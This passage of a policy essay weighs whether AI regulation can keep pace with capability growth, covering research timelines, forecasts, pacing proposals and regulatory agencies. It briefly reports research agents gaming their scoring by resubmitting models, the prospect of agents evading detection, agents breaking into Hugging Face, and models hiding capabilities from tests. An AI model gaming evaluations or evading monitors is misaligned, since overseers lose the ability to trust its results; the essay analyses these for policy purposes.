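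Some deadlines may already have passed. OpenAI has rated two models "Critical" in cybersecurity and given customers access to both. The models' safeguards may keep the risk acceptable, but if the ability itself is the danger, it is too late to set a rule before models with that ability are in use. "In use" must also include use inside the company, because a developer could lose control of a model before releasing it.

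Suppose, for illustration, that F is equally likely to be one, three or five years, that R and C together take two years, and that D is equally likely to be two, four or eight years. That gives nine equally likely combinations of F and D.

| Change to the example | Combinations in which the rule comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 4 of 9 |
| The legal steps take 18 months less | 6 of 9 |
| The dangerous system arrives 18 months later | 6 of 9 |
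| AI progress doubles in speed, but research on the boundary does not | 1 of 9 |
| Both double in speed | 2 of 9 |

Shortening the legal steps helps exactly as much as delaying the danger by the same amount. In the last row, AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up AI development, but the odds still get worse because legislatures and compliance departments work at their old pace. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

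### What changes while a study runs

The trial that tested whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory began in June 2025, and its authors published the results in February 2026. Several estimates from 2026 put the doubling time of METR's time horizon for software tasks at about four months. If horizons double every *d* months, then during a study that lasts *T* months they grow by a factor of

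2^(T/d) = 2^(8/4) = 4

So when the results came out, the best models could probably complete software tasks about four times as long as those the best models could complete when the trial began. That estimate depends on the doubling time. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes the trend from 2019 through 2025 as a little less than two doublings a year, and at that rate task length would have slightly more than doubled. A model that can complete software tasks four times as long also may not be four times as much help to someone growing cells.

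The leading model changes even faster. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many test scores, the median time a model stays in first place is about seven weeks. At that rate, the leader could change about five times during an eight-month study.

Slow research weakens evidence that models are safe more than evidence that they are dangerous. If a trial shows that a model greatly helps novices, its stronger successors probably help them too, so a government could still rely on the finding years later. But a reassuring result applies only to the models in the trial.

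Researchers can save time by building reusable tests. Once the UK's AI Security Institute had its simulated company network, it could add results for new models within about a month. But researchers can't make human cells grow much faster, and even computer tests become less useful over time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Evaluators therefore have to keep building new tests, and F also includes the time that takes.

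### Whether progress is speeding up

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and it published its findings a week later. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR estimated that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI in development, though it was very unsure of that number. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

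This resembles the fourth or fifth row of the table. But the estimate may be too high, because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may be too low if automation soon takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work. In an informal poll, employees guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR dismissed the poll as very weak evidence.

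One deadline may have passed here too. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration." RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Cotra's own record shows how hard it is to estimate D. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would be under 15 hours. By early March, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, and she thought her forecast was much too low. The 95 percent interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the starting point for the next forecast was uncertain.

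Some evidence points to slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's tests with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than in tests. At OpenAI, the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Real work is messier than the tests, and its success often can't be checked automatically.

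Naam and METR may both be right, because they measure different things. Which trend applies to D depends on the kind of task an attack resembles. Taking over a network has a clear goal that a program can check, so the faster trend may be the better guide. Running a secret operation for months among suspicious people is probably more like ordinary office work, so the slower trend would apply.

### How much time the forecasts leave

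Well-known forecasts differ by more than 20 years, partly because they are about different things.

| Source | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, in its 2025 work | Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every mental task | 2027 or 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher that can carry out larger projects by itself | March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

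OpenAI's date is a target, not a neutral forecast. The panel's date is a median that assumes such AI arrives before 2100, which the typical panelist thought 80 percent likely. The institute's superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 2047. The AI Futures Project has revised its dates since 2025.

March 2028 is 15 months from December 2026, about half of Green-Lowe's optimistic estimate for the legal steps alone. If an automated researcher is the danger, ordinary legislation would probably come too late even if scientists found the boundary immediately. The AI Futures Project's dates would be no easier to meet, but the panel's date leaves 24 years, which is plenty of time.

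But the panel did not forecast when a dangerous system would arrive. A model could help someone make a biological weapon long before it outperformed nine in ten accountants, lawyers and architects. The 2050 date is therefore a reasonable estimate of D only for harms that require ability in nearly everything. For more specialized harms, the deadline could be much earlier.

A warning from Anthropic's chief executive comes closer to what a legislator needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would far exceed the damage figure in California's law. His timeline would put D between March and September 2027, too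 soon for almost any new law. However, this is one executive's worry rather than a measured trend, and he was using it to argue for a slowdown.

### More people, money and access

The simplest way to shorten F is to pay for more research. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's growth, estimated that in 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related subjects such as governance. The Alignment Project, an international research fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute, started that year with £15 million. A single frontier training run can cost far more.

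Doubling the staff would not halve the time, because new researchers need training, often from the experienced people whose work is most urgent, and some steps have to be done in sequence. Money helps most when a study's sample is too small. A larger biology trial could have given a much clearer answer in the same eight weeks, if its organizers had found enough space and people.

Access to models may save more time than more funding would. Outsiders who have to wait for a model's release can't start studying it until it is already in use. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported in November that such evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks companies are granting less access than they promised, because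 protecting trade secrets makes full access expensive and annoying.

Access also doesn't guarantee findings that others can use. Anthropic had the right to censor METR's report and, according to Infobae, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. It did so because the details could help other developers move faster, which is a real concern. But an agency that based a rule on the report would have to defend the rule in court without that evidence, or first obtain the power to see it.

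### Alignment research by AI agents

AI might do some of the research itself. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this by having agents powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

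For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, and had about 30 minutes on one advanced chip to try it. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five safety tests. The agents could see one another's results before trying again.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

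(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test, where 1 is a perfect score, would have made half the possible improvement. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares across tests, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that made 60 percent of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40 percent but score zero here, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing only the easy tests. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, and they kept one safety test hidden from the agents.

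The agents' top method improved the model on the hidden test for all ten problems. Experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the ten, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

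In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 percent. The score covers only the ten problems in the study.

The agents did well because tests already existed for their tasks. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures have no such tests, and that some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. They think alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these agents tried hard to avoid detection, and one that did might not be caught.

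Legislators lack a trustworthy test of how dangerous a model is. Agents that raise scores on existing tests could make models safer and might delay the danger, but they do less to show where a legal line should go. If agents learn to invent good tests, F could fall quickly, though people would still have to decide whether to trust a test that an AI system had written for its successors.

### Slowing the frontier

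If research can't go much faster, governments or companies could try to lengthen D. Amodei thinks that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about later dangers. He considers today's models a "gold mine" of insight, and wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment. In the invented example, a delay of that length made the rule more likely to come first.

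Amodei's later essay proposes requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will adopt a 14-day version as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, the waits would total 84 days.

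Waiting periods may delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by more than the sum of the waits, but the delay is still short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might accelerate. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed ASI by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the best AI model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

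The 60-day wait gained 2.1 days for each day of waiting. If that ratio held, gaining one year would require waiting about 174 days for each new model, and gaining two years would require waiting almost a year. The ratio was higher for the 14-day wait, at 2.6, so it may fall further as waits get longer, and the waits needed could be longer than these estimates. These figures come from a single model of events that have never happened, but they suggest that the current proposal would not gain the time Amodei wants.

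A compulsory speed limit would also need a law or an agreement, and it would have to take effect before the models it is meant to slow are built. Amodei accepts that passing laws takes time and wants companies to set standards in parallel, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

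### When it is too early and when it is too late

Amodei's point about 2023 is an example of an older problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change when it is new, but people don't yet know enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol, because refineries and car engines had developed around it.

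Collingridge wanted decision-makers to watch for mistakes and prefer choices they could easily reverse, rather than wait for better forecasts, which he thought would usually fail. A reporting duty fits that advice better than the release of a model's parameters, which nobody can take back once people have copied them. AI makes the dilemma harder if systems develop in months, because the period in which people know enough to act and can still do so easily may be very short.

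Leicht's *A Moving Target* gives a recent example of acting too early. The EU first wrote its AI Act around particular uses of AI, before general-purpose models became the main concern. Officials then added a compute threshold and pre-release duties, but developers began to rely more on longer reasoning and staged releases, and the Act needed further adjustment through its code of practice. Leicht wrote this in July 2025, just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws. He agreed with the vote but did not think anyone knew enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively.

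He doubts that better indicators will settle the timing. Officials can see where companies build data centres, but the same chips can serve many kinds of AI, so their location reveals little about the next method. Effects on jobs or actual harm are easier to observe, but they could appear suddenly, when it is too late to prepare. He also considers a law that takes effect only when AI passes a set test. Companies won't know whether their models meet a vague test, but if the test is specific, they can train a model to get around it or to hide what it can do. A legislator also gets little credit for a law that does nothing for years.

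Green-Lowe did not think the prospect of a threshold becoming obsolete was a reason to wait. He thought delay would make sense only if thresholds would be easier to set later or if an outdated law would do more harm than good. He rejected the first possibility because he expected the technology to change faster each year, so waiting for it to settle down would leave an even less stable target. METR's findings at Anthropic give this some support.

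On the second, he put the cost of his organization's proposals at about $60 million a year for government and $1 billion for industry. Against this he set a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion casualties, valuing each life at $1 million:

0.001 × 10⁹ × $10⁶ = $1 trillion

The result depends almost entirely on the assumed 0.1 percent chance. If the chance were one in a million, the benefit would be $1 billion, about one year's cost. He also argued that a law can achieve its purpose before it becomes outdated. One that prevented an engineered pandemic in 2028 would have been worth passing even if it were useless by 2032.

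The two men disagree mainly about how much harm a badly aimed law would do. Green-Lowe counted paperwork and audits, which are cheap compared with training a frontier model. Leicht fears that a mistaken rule will become hard to remove and will use up political support that a better one will need. Which of them is right depends on the rule. A duty to report test results would do little lasting damage if the test turned out to be poor, while a licensing system built around the wrong measure could protect established companies for years. Leicht himself favoured acting at once on transparency and state capacity, because he thought the need to regulate could arise quickly.

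## What a regulator staffed in advance could do

Leicht and Green-Lowe disagreed about rules, but both wanted the government to start building its own expertise immediately. That leads to the fourth premise, that an agency staffed before a finding would act on it faster than one created afterwards. Hiring takes time, but it is only one of several delays between a finding and a working rule, so even a fully staffed agency can be slow.

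### What an agency has to build

Before it can act on a finding about dangerous AI, an agency needs technical staff, access to models and company information, secure computing, working relations with researchers, rehearsed procedures and a budget, as well as legal powers.

The early history of the British and American institutes gives a rough idea of how long some of these take. The British government announced £100 million for a task force on frontier AI in April 2023. The task force became the AI Safety Institute in November and published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the announcement. The American government announced its own institute in November 2023 and signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, about ten months later. Both governments were in a hurry, so a less favoured agency might take longer.

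| Component | Time to build | Delay it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | About a year to a first useful team, judging by the UK | Recruiting and training people after the finding |
| Access to models and company information | About ten months for the first American agreements, which were voluntary | Negotiating over what officials may see |
| Secure computing | Probably months, for purchase and security approval | Waiting to run tests on models that companies won't let out of their control |
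| Relations with researchers | Probably years, because they depend on trust | Finding out whom to ask and whether to believe the answer |
| Rehearsed procedures | Weeks for an exercise, repeated as staff leave | Arguing about who decides |
| Budget | Up to a year, if the agency must wait for the next annual budget | Waiting for money to do everything else |

These delays partly overlap. In an invented example, an agency needs six months to hire staff. The staff then spend 12 months setting up secure computing, nine months obtaining access and six months drafting a rule, all at the same time. Public comment and review take another nine months. The total is

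6 + max(12, 9, 6) + 9 = 27 months

| Ready before the finding | Months from finding to rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Staff | 21 |
| Staff and access | 21 |
| Staff and computing | 18 |
| Staff, computing and access | 15 |

Access alone saves no time here, because the agency still has to wait for its computers, and hiring more staff does not remove the last nine months of delay. A government that pays for staff but not for the slowest of the other components will therefore save less time than it expects.

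What a regulator learns from access also goes out of date, because companies keep changing their models. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have large developers report confidentially every quarter on how far they have automated AI research, and disclose material changes within four business days. An agency with a year of these reports could use them as a baseline for judging a sudden acceleration, whereas an agency created afterwards would have to reconstruct that baseline from whatever records the companies had kept.

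### The Center for AI Policy's model law

The most detailed design for such an agency comes from the Center for AI Policy, which wrote two versions of a model law. Its *Release* (2024) proposed a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration that would issue permits, monitor hardware and respond to emergencies. *RTFB*, Zvi's section-by-section review of the bill, describes four tiers of concern, with separate permits at the third tier for hardware, training, possession of a model's parameters and deployment.

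The bill would have started with rough numbers and let officials improve them. A model trained with at least 10^24 FLOP would start in the second tier, where its developer would have to test it every month. If it scored 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks, it would count as high-concern, and the developer would have to stop training and report to the agency. These tests would catch some models that the compute figure had placed too low. Developers of systems that the law covered unnecessarily, such as weather forecasters and navigation tools, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. Zvi objected to the inclusion of image generators on the same list, and thought that exemptions should depend mainly on what a system can do rather than on its stated purpose.

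An Office of Standards would keep revising the technical thresholds, and the agency would have to review those for high-concern systems by September 1 each year. If the length of software tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold between annual reviews. A standing office could revise the thresholds between reviews, an advantage over asking a legislature to amend a statute.

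It also matters whether officials can correct thresholds in both directions. Zvi noticed that the bill told officials to fix inadequate thresholds but didn't tell them to relax unnecessary ones. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, has the opposite bias. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, officials could only raise its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They may well need to lower it as algorithms improve.

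Citizens could petition the agency about a new kind of threat, and the agency would have to respond. That might bring in warnings from people officials would never have thought to consult. But anyone with a chatbot can now write a thousand plausible petitions in an afternoon, so a small staff would need a way to group or reject them quickly.

The bill gave panels of three officials 60 days to decide on each permit application. That is longer than the 25 days OpenAI took to settle its doubts about Astra or the roughly seven weeks that the median top-ranked model stays first on Epoch AI's capability index. For the most dangerous tier, "extremely high-concern" systems, the bill allowed 12 months to write a definition and 30 months to set deployment requirements. An agency staffed earlier could have started both tasks sooner.

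The 2025 version looks simpler. It exempts narrow systems and developers that spend less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). The $1 billion threshold is easy to apply, but it would miss a cheap model that had learned dangerous abilities from an expensive one. Independent auditors would examine the systems that aren't exempt, and a Frontier AI Administration would review the audits before issuing deployment permits. A separate team of government experts would follow trends in AI and inform other agencies. That team comes closest to staffing in advance, because it would be useful even if nobody had yet found a reliable boundary for catastrophic risk.

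Green-Lowe said the $1 billion a year that the Center's policies would cost industry was less than 1 percent of the industry's 2025 revenue. That would require revenue of more than $100 billion, so he was probably counting many more businesses than the specialist companies that train frontier models. His estimate of $60 million a year in government costs looks low, since Britain spends more than that on an institute that tests models but does not license any.

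### Preparing without a commitment

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose much of the same regulatory apparatus, but without the permits. They argue that relying on the market protects outsiders too little from harm, while strict precaution gives little guidance about what to restrict. They want expert staff, secure testing and flexible powers in place early. They also propose that governments collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, share findings with allies and publish voluntary standards for protecting model parameters from theft.

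The two designs differ most in what happens if no boundary ever appears. The Center's agency would still be using rough scores to decide applications. Winter and Bullock's agency would have cost taxpayers money but stopped no products. A government unsure about the first three premises therefore has more reason to choose Winter and Bullock's design.

But an agency that has no permits to issue will learn less about issuing them. Its staff could become very good at testing a model's hacking skills and still have no experience telling a company to delay a launch or defending that decision to the company's lawyers. Exercises would help, such as giving a team the evidence that was available a month before a past model's release and timing how long the team takes to reach a decision and write it down.

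### What governments have in late 2026

Britain has gone furthest in building technical capacity. Its AI Security Institute has listed more than 100 technical staff, but it has no power to block a release, and companies choose whether to let it test their models.

The American counterpart has much less money and has had an unstable year. It was renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put its budget in November at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) put it at $15 million. The two figures may cover different things, but either is small for a country with most of the leading developers.

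The ratio implies a British budget of about $80 million, or very roughly $800,000 for each of 100 technical staff once computing, grants and support are included. At that rate, other budgets would pay for these teams:

| Budget | Approximate technical staff |
|---|---|
| $10 million (CAISSI, according to the Associated Press) | 12 |
| $15 million (CAISSI, according to Trahan's office) | 19 |
| $60 million (Green-Lowe's estimate) | 75 |
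| $100 million (a June 2026 draft bill) | 125 |

The $100 million comes from the Great American AI Act, a draft by Trahan and her fellow representative Jay Obernolte. It would also have let the center pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. A month later the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce instead. The LessWrong post found no budget or special hiring authority for the new office, though the sponsors could still add them. Within 180 days the office would have to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, rules for licensing outside assessors and procedures for confidential incident reports. If it took six months to find an Under Secretary and hire a staff, the deadline would arrive before anyone had drafted a rule, a delay that advance staffing would remove.

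The center also had troubles that money would not have prevented. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), the administration's first choice for director in April was Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. He was gone within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that his replacement, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. The head of the center's parent institute has run the center since. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) sent a letter asking about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its evaluations, and the Associated Press found in November that publication had stopped. This hurts outside researchers, who can't check or build on unpublished tests.

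CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House because coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult. If they do, the center's findings might reach decision-makers sooner, but critics told the Associated Press that the findings might also reach the public in altered form, or not at all.

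In Brussels, the AI Office has more formal authority and can demand information from developers and fine them. The European Commission put its staff at more than 125 in 2025, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists, and they work on far more than catastrophic risk. The office still depends on companies to tell it when something has gone wrong, and it can't respond quickly to an incident it hasn't heard about. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and that the scope of the reporting duty is legally uncertain.

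American states have mostly given the work to offices set up for other purposes. In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*. New York placed its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Illinois relies heavily on outside auditors. Using existing agencies saves time because they already have duty officers, secure mail and lawyers, but emergency staff may not know how to interpret a report that a model deceived its monitors.

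### Who would use the capacity

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, described a "chicken-and-egg problem" to a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca). Testing and certification are hard to build before they are required because they have no customers, but legislators hesitate to require tests that nobody is equipped to carry out. He suggested starting with something modest, such as child-safety tests, or requiring developers to state a system's purpose so that others can assess whether the system is fit for it.

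His argument applies better to private testing firms than to government institutes. A firm needs paying clients, while a government can fund an institute because ministers want the answers. The British and American institutes both began testing before any law required companies to cooperate. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, kept cooperation voluntary by directing agencies to set up a framework for access to models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Companies can have their own reasons to support government testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation, notes that OpenAI asked for a stronger American center. OpenAI also asked for federal law to override state laws, so it may have hoped to deal with one regulator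 instead of several.

Aguirre's argument does show a weakness in relying on voluntary demand. A company can withdraw its cooperation just when a test matters most, and without access, the agency's expertise may be of little use.

### Pay and idle staff

AI companies can pay researchers far more than governments usually do. The Center's 2024 bill would have let its agency hire faster and pay many staff 150 percent of base pay. The ordinary federal scale stops a little below $200,000, so the highest salary under the bill would have been just under $300,000. A year's work would cost about the same at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues used for the safety researchers in their study, but AI companies pay their most sought-after people far more.

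An agency may not need the people who design the companies' models, because designing a fair test requires different skills. The British institute has built a respected team without matching the companies' pay. Some researchers will accept a lower salary for independence or for the chance to compare models from every major company. An agency that can't publish its work or keep a director loses those advantages, so the American center's past year may hurt recruitment more than its pay scale does.

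Staff hired to wait for a boundary could have nothing to do, and either lose their skills or find unnecessary work. This seems unlikely for evaluators, since new models arrive every few weeks and old tests soon become too easy. It is more plausible for permit examiners. Under the 2024 bill, a developer would need a new permit to add features not mentioned in its original training permit, and Zvi could not tell what counted as a feature. An underused agency could easily interpret the word broadly. Governments could avoid this by hiring evaluators and a few rule-writers first, and training examiners from other agencies to join them when needed.

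### Capture by industry

The Center included several protections against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The agency would have to publish the exceptions it granted, and citizens could protest decisions and expect a prompt answer. A Deputy Administrator for the Public Interest would investigate misconduct inside the agency. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab within the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving.

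Zvi worried about staff moving between companies and government but thought the three-year rules might be too harsh. The rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates, since many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Burns could have been ineligible for a senior post under the 2024 bill, depending on when he left Anthropic. Barring officials from decisions about a former employer would exclude fewer candidates, though an official might still hope to return to the industry later.

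The bill's scoring system worried Zvi more. The agency would score an applicant's reputation and resources as well as its safety plans, so a company could follow every written rule and still be refused. Officials could use that discretion to protect established companies from newcomers, or to punish a company the president disliked. But Zvi thought that if meeting a fixed list of requirements guaranteed approval, developers would find ways around the list. Any agency staffed before the boundary is known will face this problem, because without a good test it must rely mostly on judgment.

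Green-Lowe answered that regulatory capture is neither automatic nor total. He cited the 2012 federal shutdown of cheap buses running from Chinatowns, which critics attributed to lobbying by larger carriers. Federal officials had found that these buses had seven times the normal rate of fatal accidents, so the shutdown may have been justified even if it also pleased competitors. Capture is hard to recognize from outside when a decision both protects the public and helps an established company.

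### Two agencies that already had the staff

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) employed thousands of scientists and reviewers when COVID-19 reached the United States. On February 4, 2020, after the government had declared an emergency, the FDA authorized a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) within a day of the request. Many public laboratories then found that one component of the CDC's test kit was unreliable.

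Hospital and university laboratories could have filled the gap with their own tests. In normal times the FDA generally let laboratories use in-house tests without its approval. During the declared emergency it expected them to get authorization first, so a declaration meant to speed things up added a requirement. On February 29 the FDA began letting qualified laboratories use tests they had validated while they prepared their applications. By then the virus had been spreading for weeks with very little testing.

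The FDA later made the opposite mistake when it let companies sell antibody tests without authorization in March, and many of the tests turned out to be inaccurate. In May it began to require applications again. The Department of Health and Human Services' inspector general described these changes in a 2022 report, *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need for COVID-19 Testing*. Expert staff helped the FDA rewrite its policy within days once it decided to, but they did not prevent the original policy from holding up good tests for more than three weeks.

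The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced the reverse problem, a product already in use that might be dangerous. A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault that had probably caused the crash, and Boeing began to redesign the software. In December, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA judged that its instructions to pilots would reduce the risk enough for the planes to keep flying while Boeing worked on the redesign.

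A second 737 MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on March 10, 2019, and killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA grounded it on March 13, saying that satellite data and evidence from the wreckage now linked the two crashes. In a September 2020 report, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing for withholding information and the FAA for poor oversight, including delegating much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

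The FAA had engineers, established procedures, the power to ground the planes the same day it decided to act, and even a numerical estimate of the danger. It lost four months between the crashes because it trusted a temporary remedy and knew too little about the software, not because it lacked staff. Access to company information would probably have helped more than extra people.

In both cases, the agency was slow to abandon its default. The FDA kept tests out of use until it had approved them, and the FAA let planes fly until someone showed they were unsafe. An AI agency staffed in advance would also have a default, and it could lose the months it saved on hiring by defending an early decision. A rehearsal might reveal this problem if it required officials to decide when they would reverse themselves. An FDA or FAA assembled after the emergency would almost certainly have done worse, though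 nobody can observe that, so neither case shows that staffing in advance is useless.

The US government has already acted quickly on AI without a purpose-built regulator. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Officials needed neither a new agency nor a scientifically defined risk threshold, which counts against the claim that a government must hire in advance to move fast. But the order also cut off Americans, who were not its target. A staff that already knew the model and its safeguards might have found a narrower restriction.

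## From a finding to a binding order

Officials could act quickly against Fable 5 because export-control law already gave them the power. That power covers foreigners' access to American technology, so it suits few other dangers. The fifth premise is that an agency would have legal powers suited to the danger and enough political backing to use them.

Suppose researchers published a convincing test tomorrow that identified dangerous models with few errors. It would have no legal force until an official turned it into a rule or an order. How long that took would depend largely on which powers legislators had already granted.

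| Route | Approximate time from finding to binding rule or order |
|---|---|
| United States, using an existing power that fits | Days |
| United States, a rule made without public comment | About two months, judging by a 2021 example |
| United States, an ordinary rule | About four years on average, in a sample of 16 |
| European Union, an amended threshold | Three to six months of scrutiny, plus drafting |
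| California, an ordinary statute | About 11 to 23 months |

The two rows on American rule-making apply only if Congress has already passed a suitable statute, which it has not done for frontier AI in general.

### Federal rules and the courts

A federal agency can make binding rules only on subjects that a statute assigns to it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it normally publishes a proposal, invites comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final rule at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. A White House office also reviews important rules twice, once at the proposal stage and once at the end, normally for up to 90 days each time. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average. The slowest took almost 14. The top model on Epoch AI's capability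 index now typically keeps its place for seven weeks. At that rate, the top model would change about 30 times in four years.

An agency can skip the comment period for "good cause", when waiting for comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts read this exception narrowly but sometimes accept it. On September 9, 2021, President Biden announced COVID-19 vaccination rules for health-care workers and for employees of large companies. Two agencies published the rules 57 days later without taking comments first. In January 2022, the Supreme Court allowed the health-care rule and blocked the one for large companies. It rejected the argument that the health department's two months of drafting showed the rule wasn't urgent.

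The two rules fared differently because they relied on different statutes. Congress had told the health department to protect patients in facilities that take federal money. In the majority's view, Congress had authorized the workplace agency to deal with dangers at work but not with a general danger to public health, and evidence that the virus was deadly could not give the agency that authority. Equally strong evidence that an AI model was dangerous would not let a consumer-protection agency withdraw it if no statute gave the agency that job.

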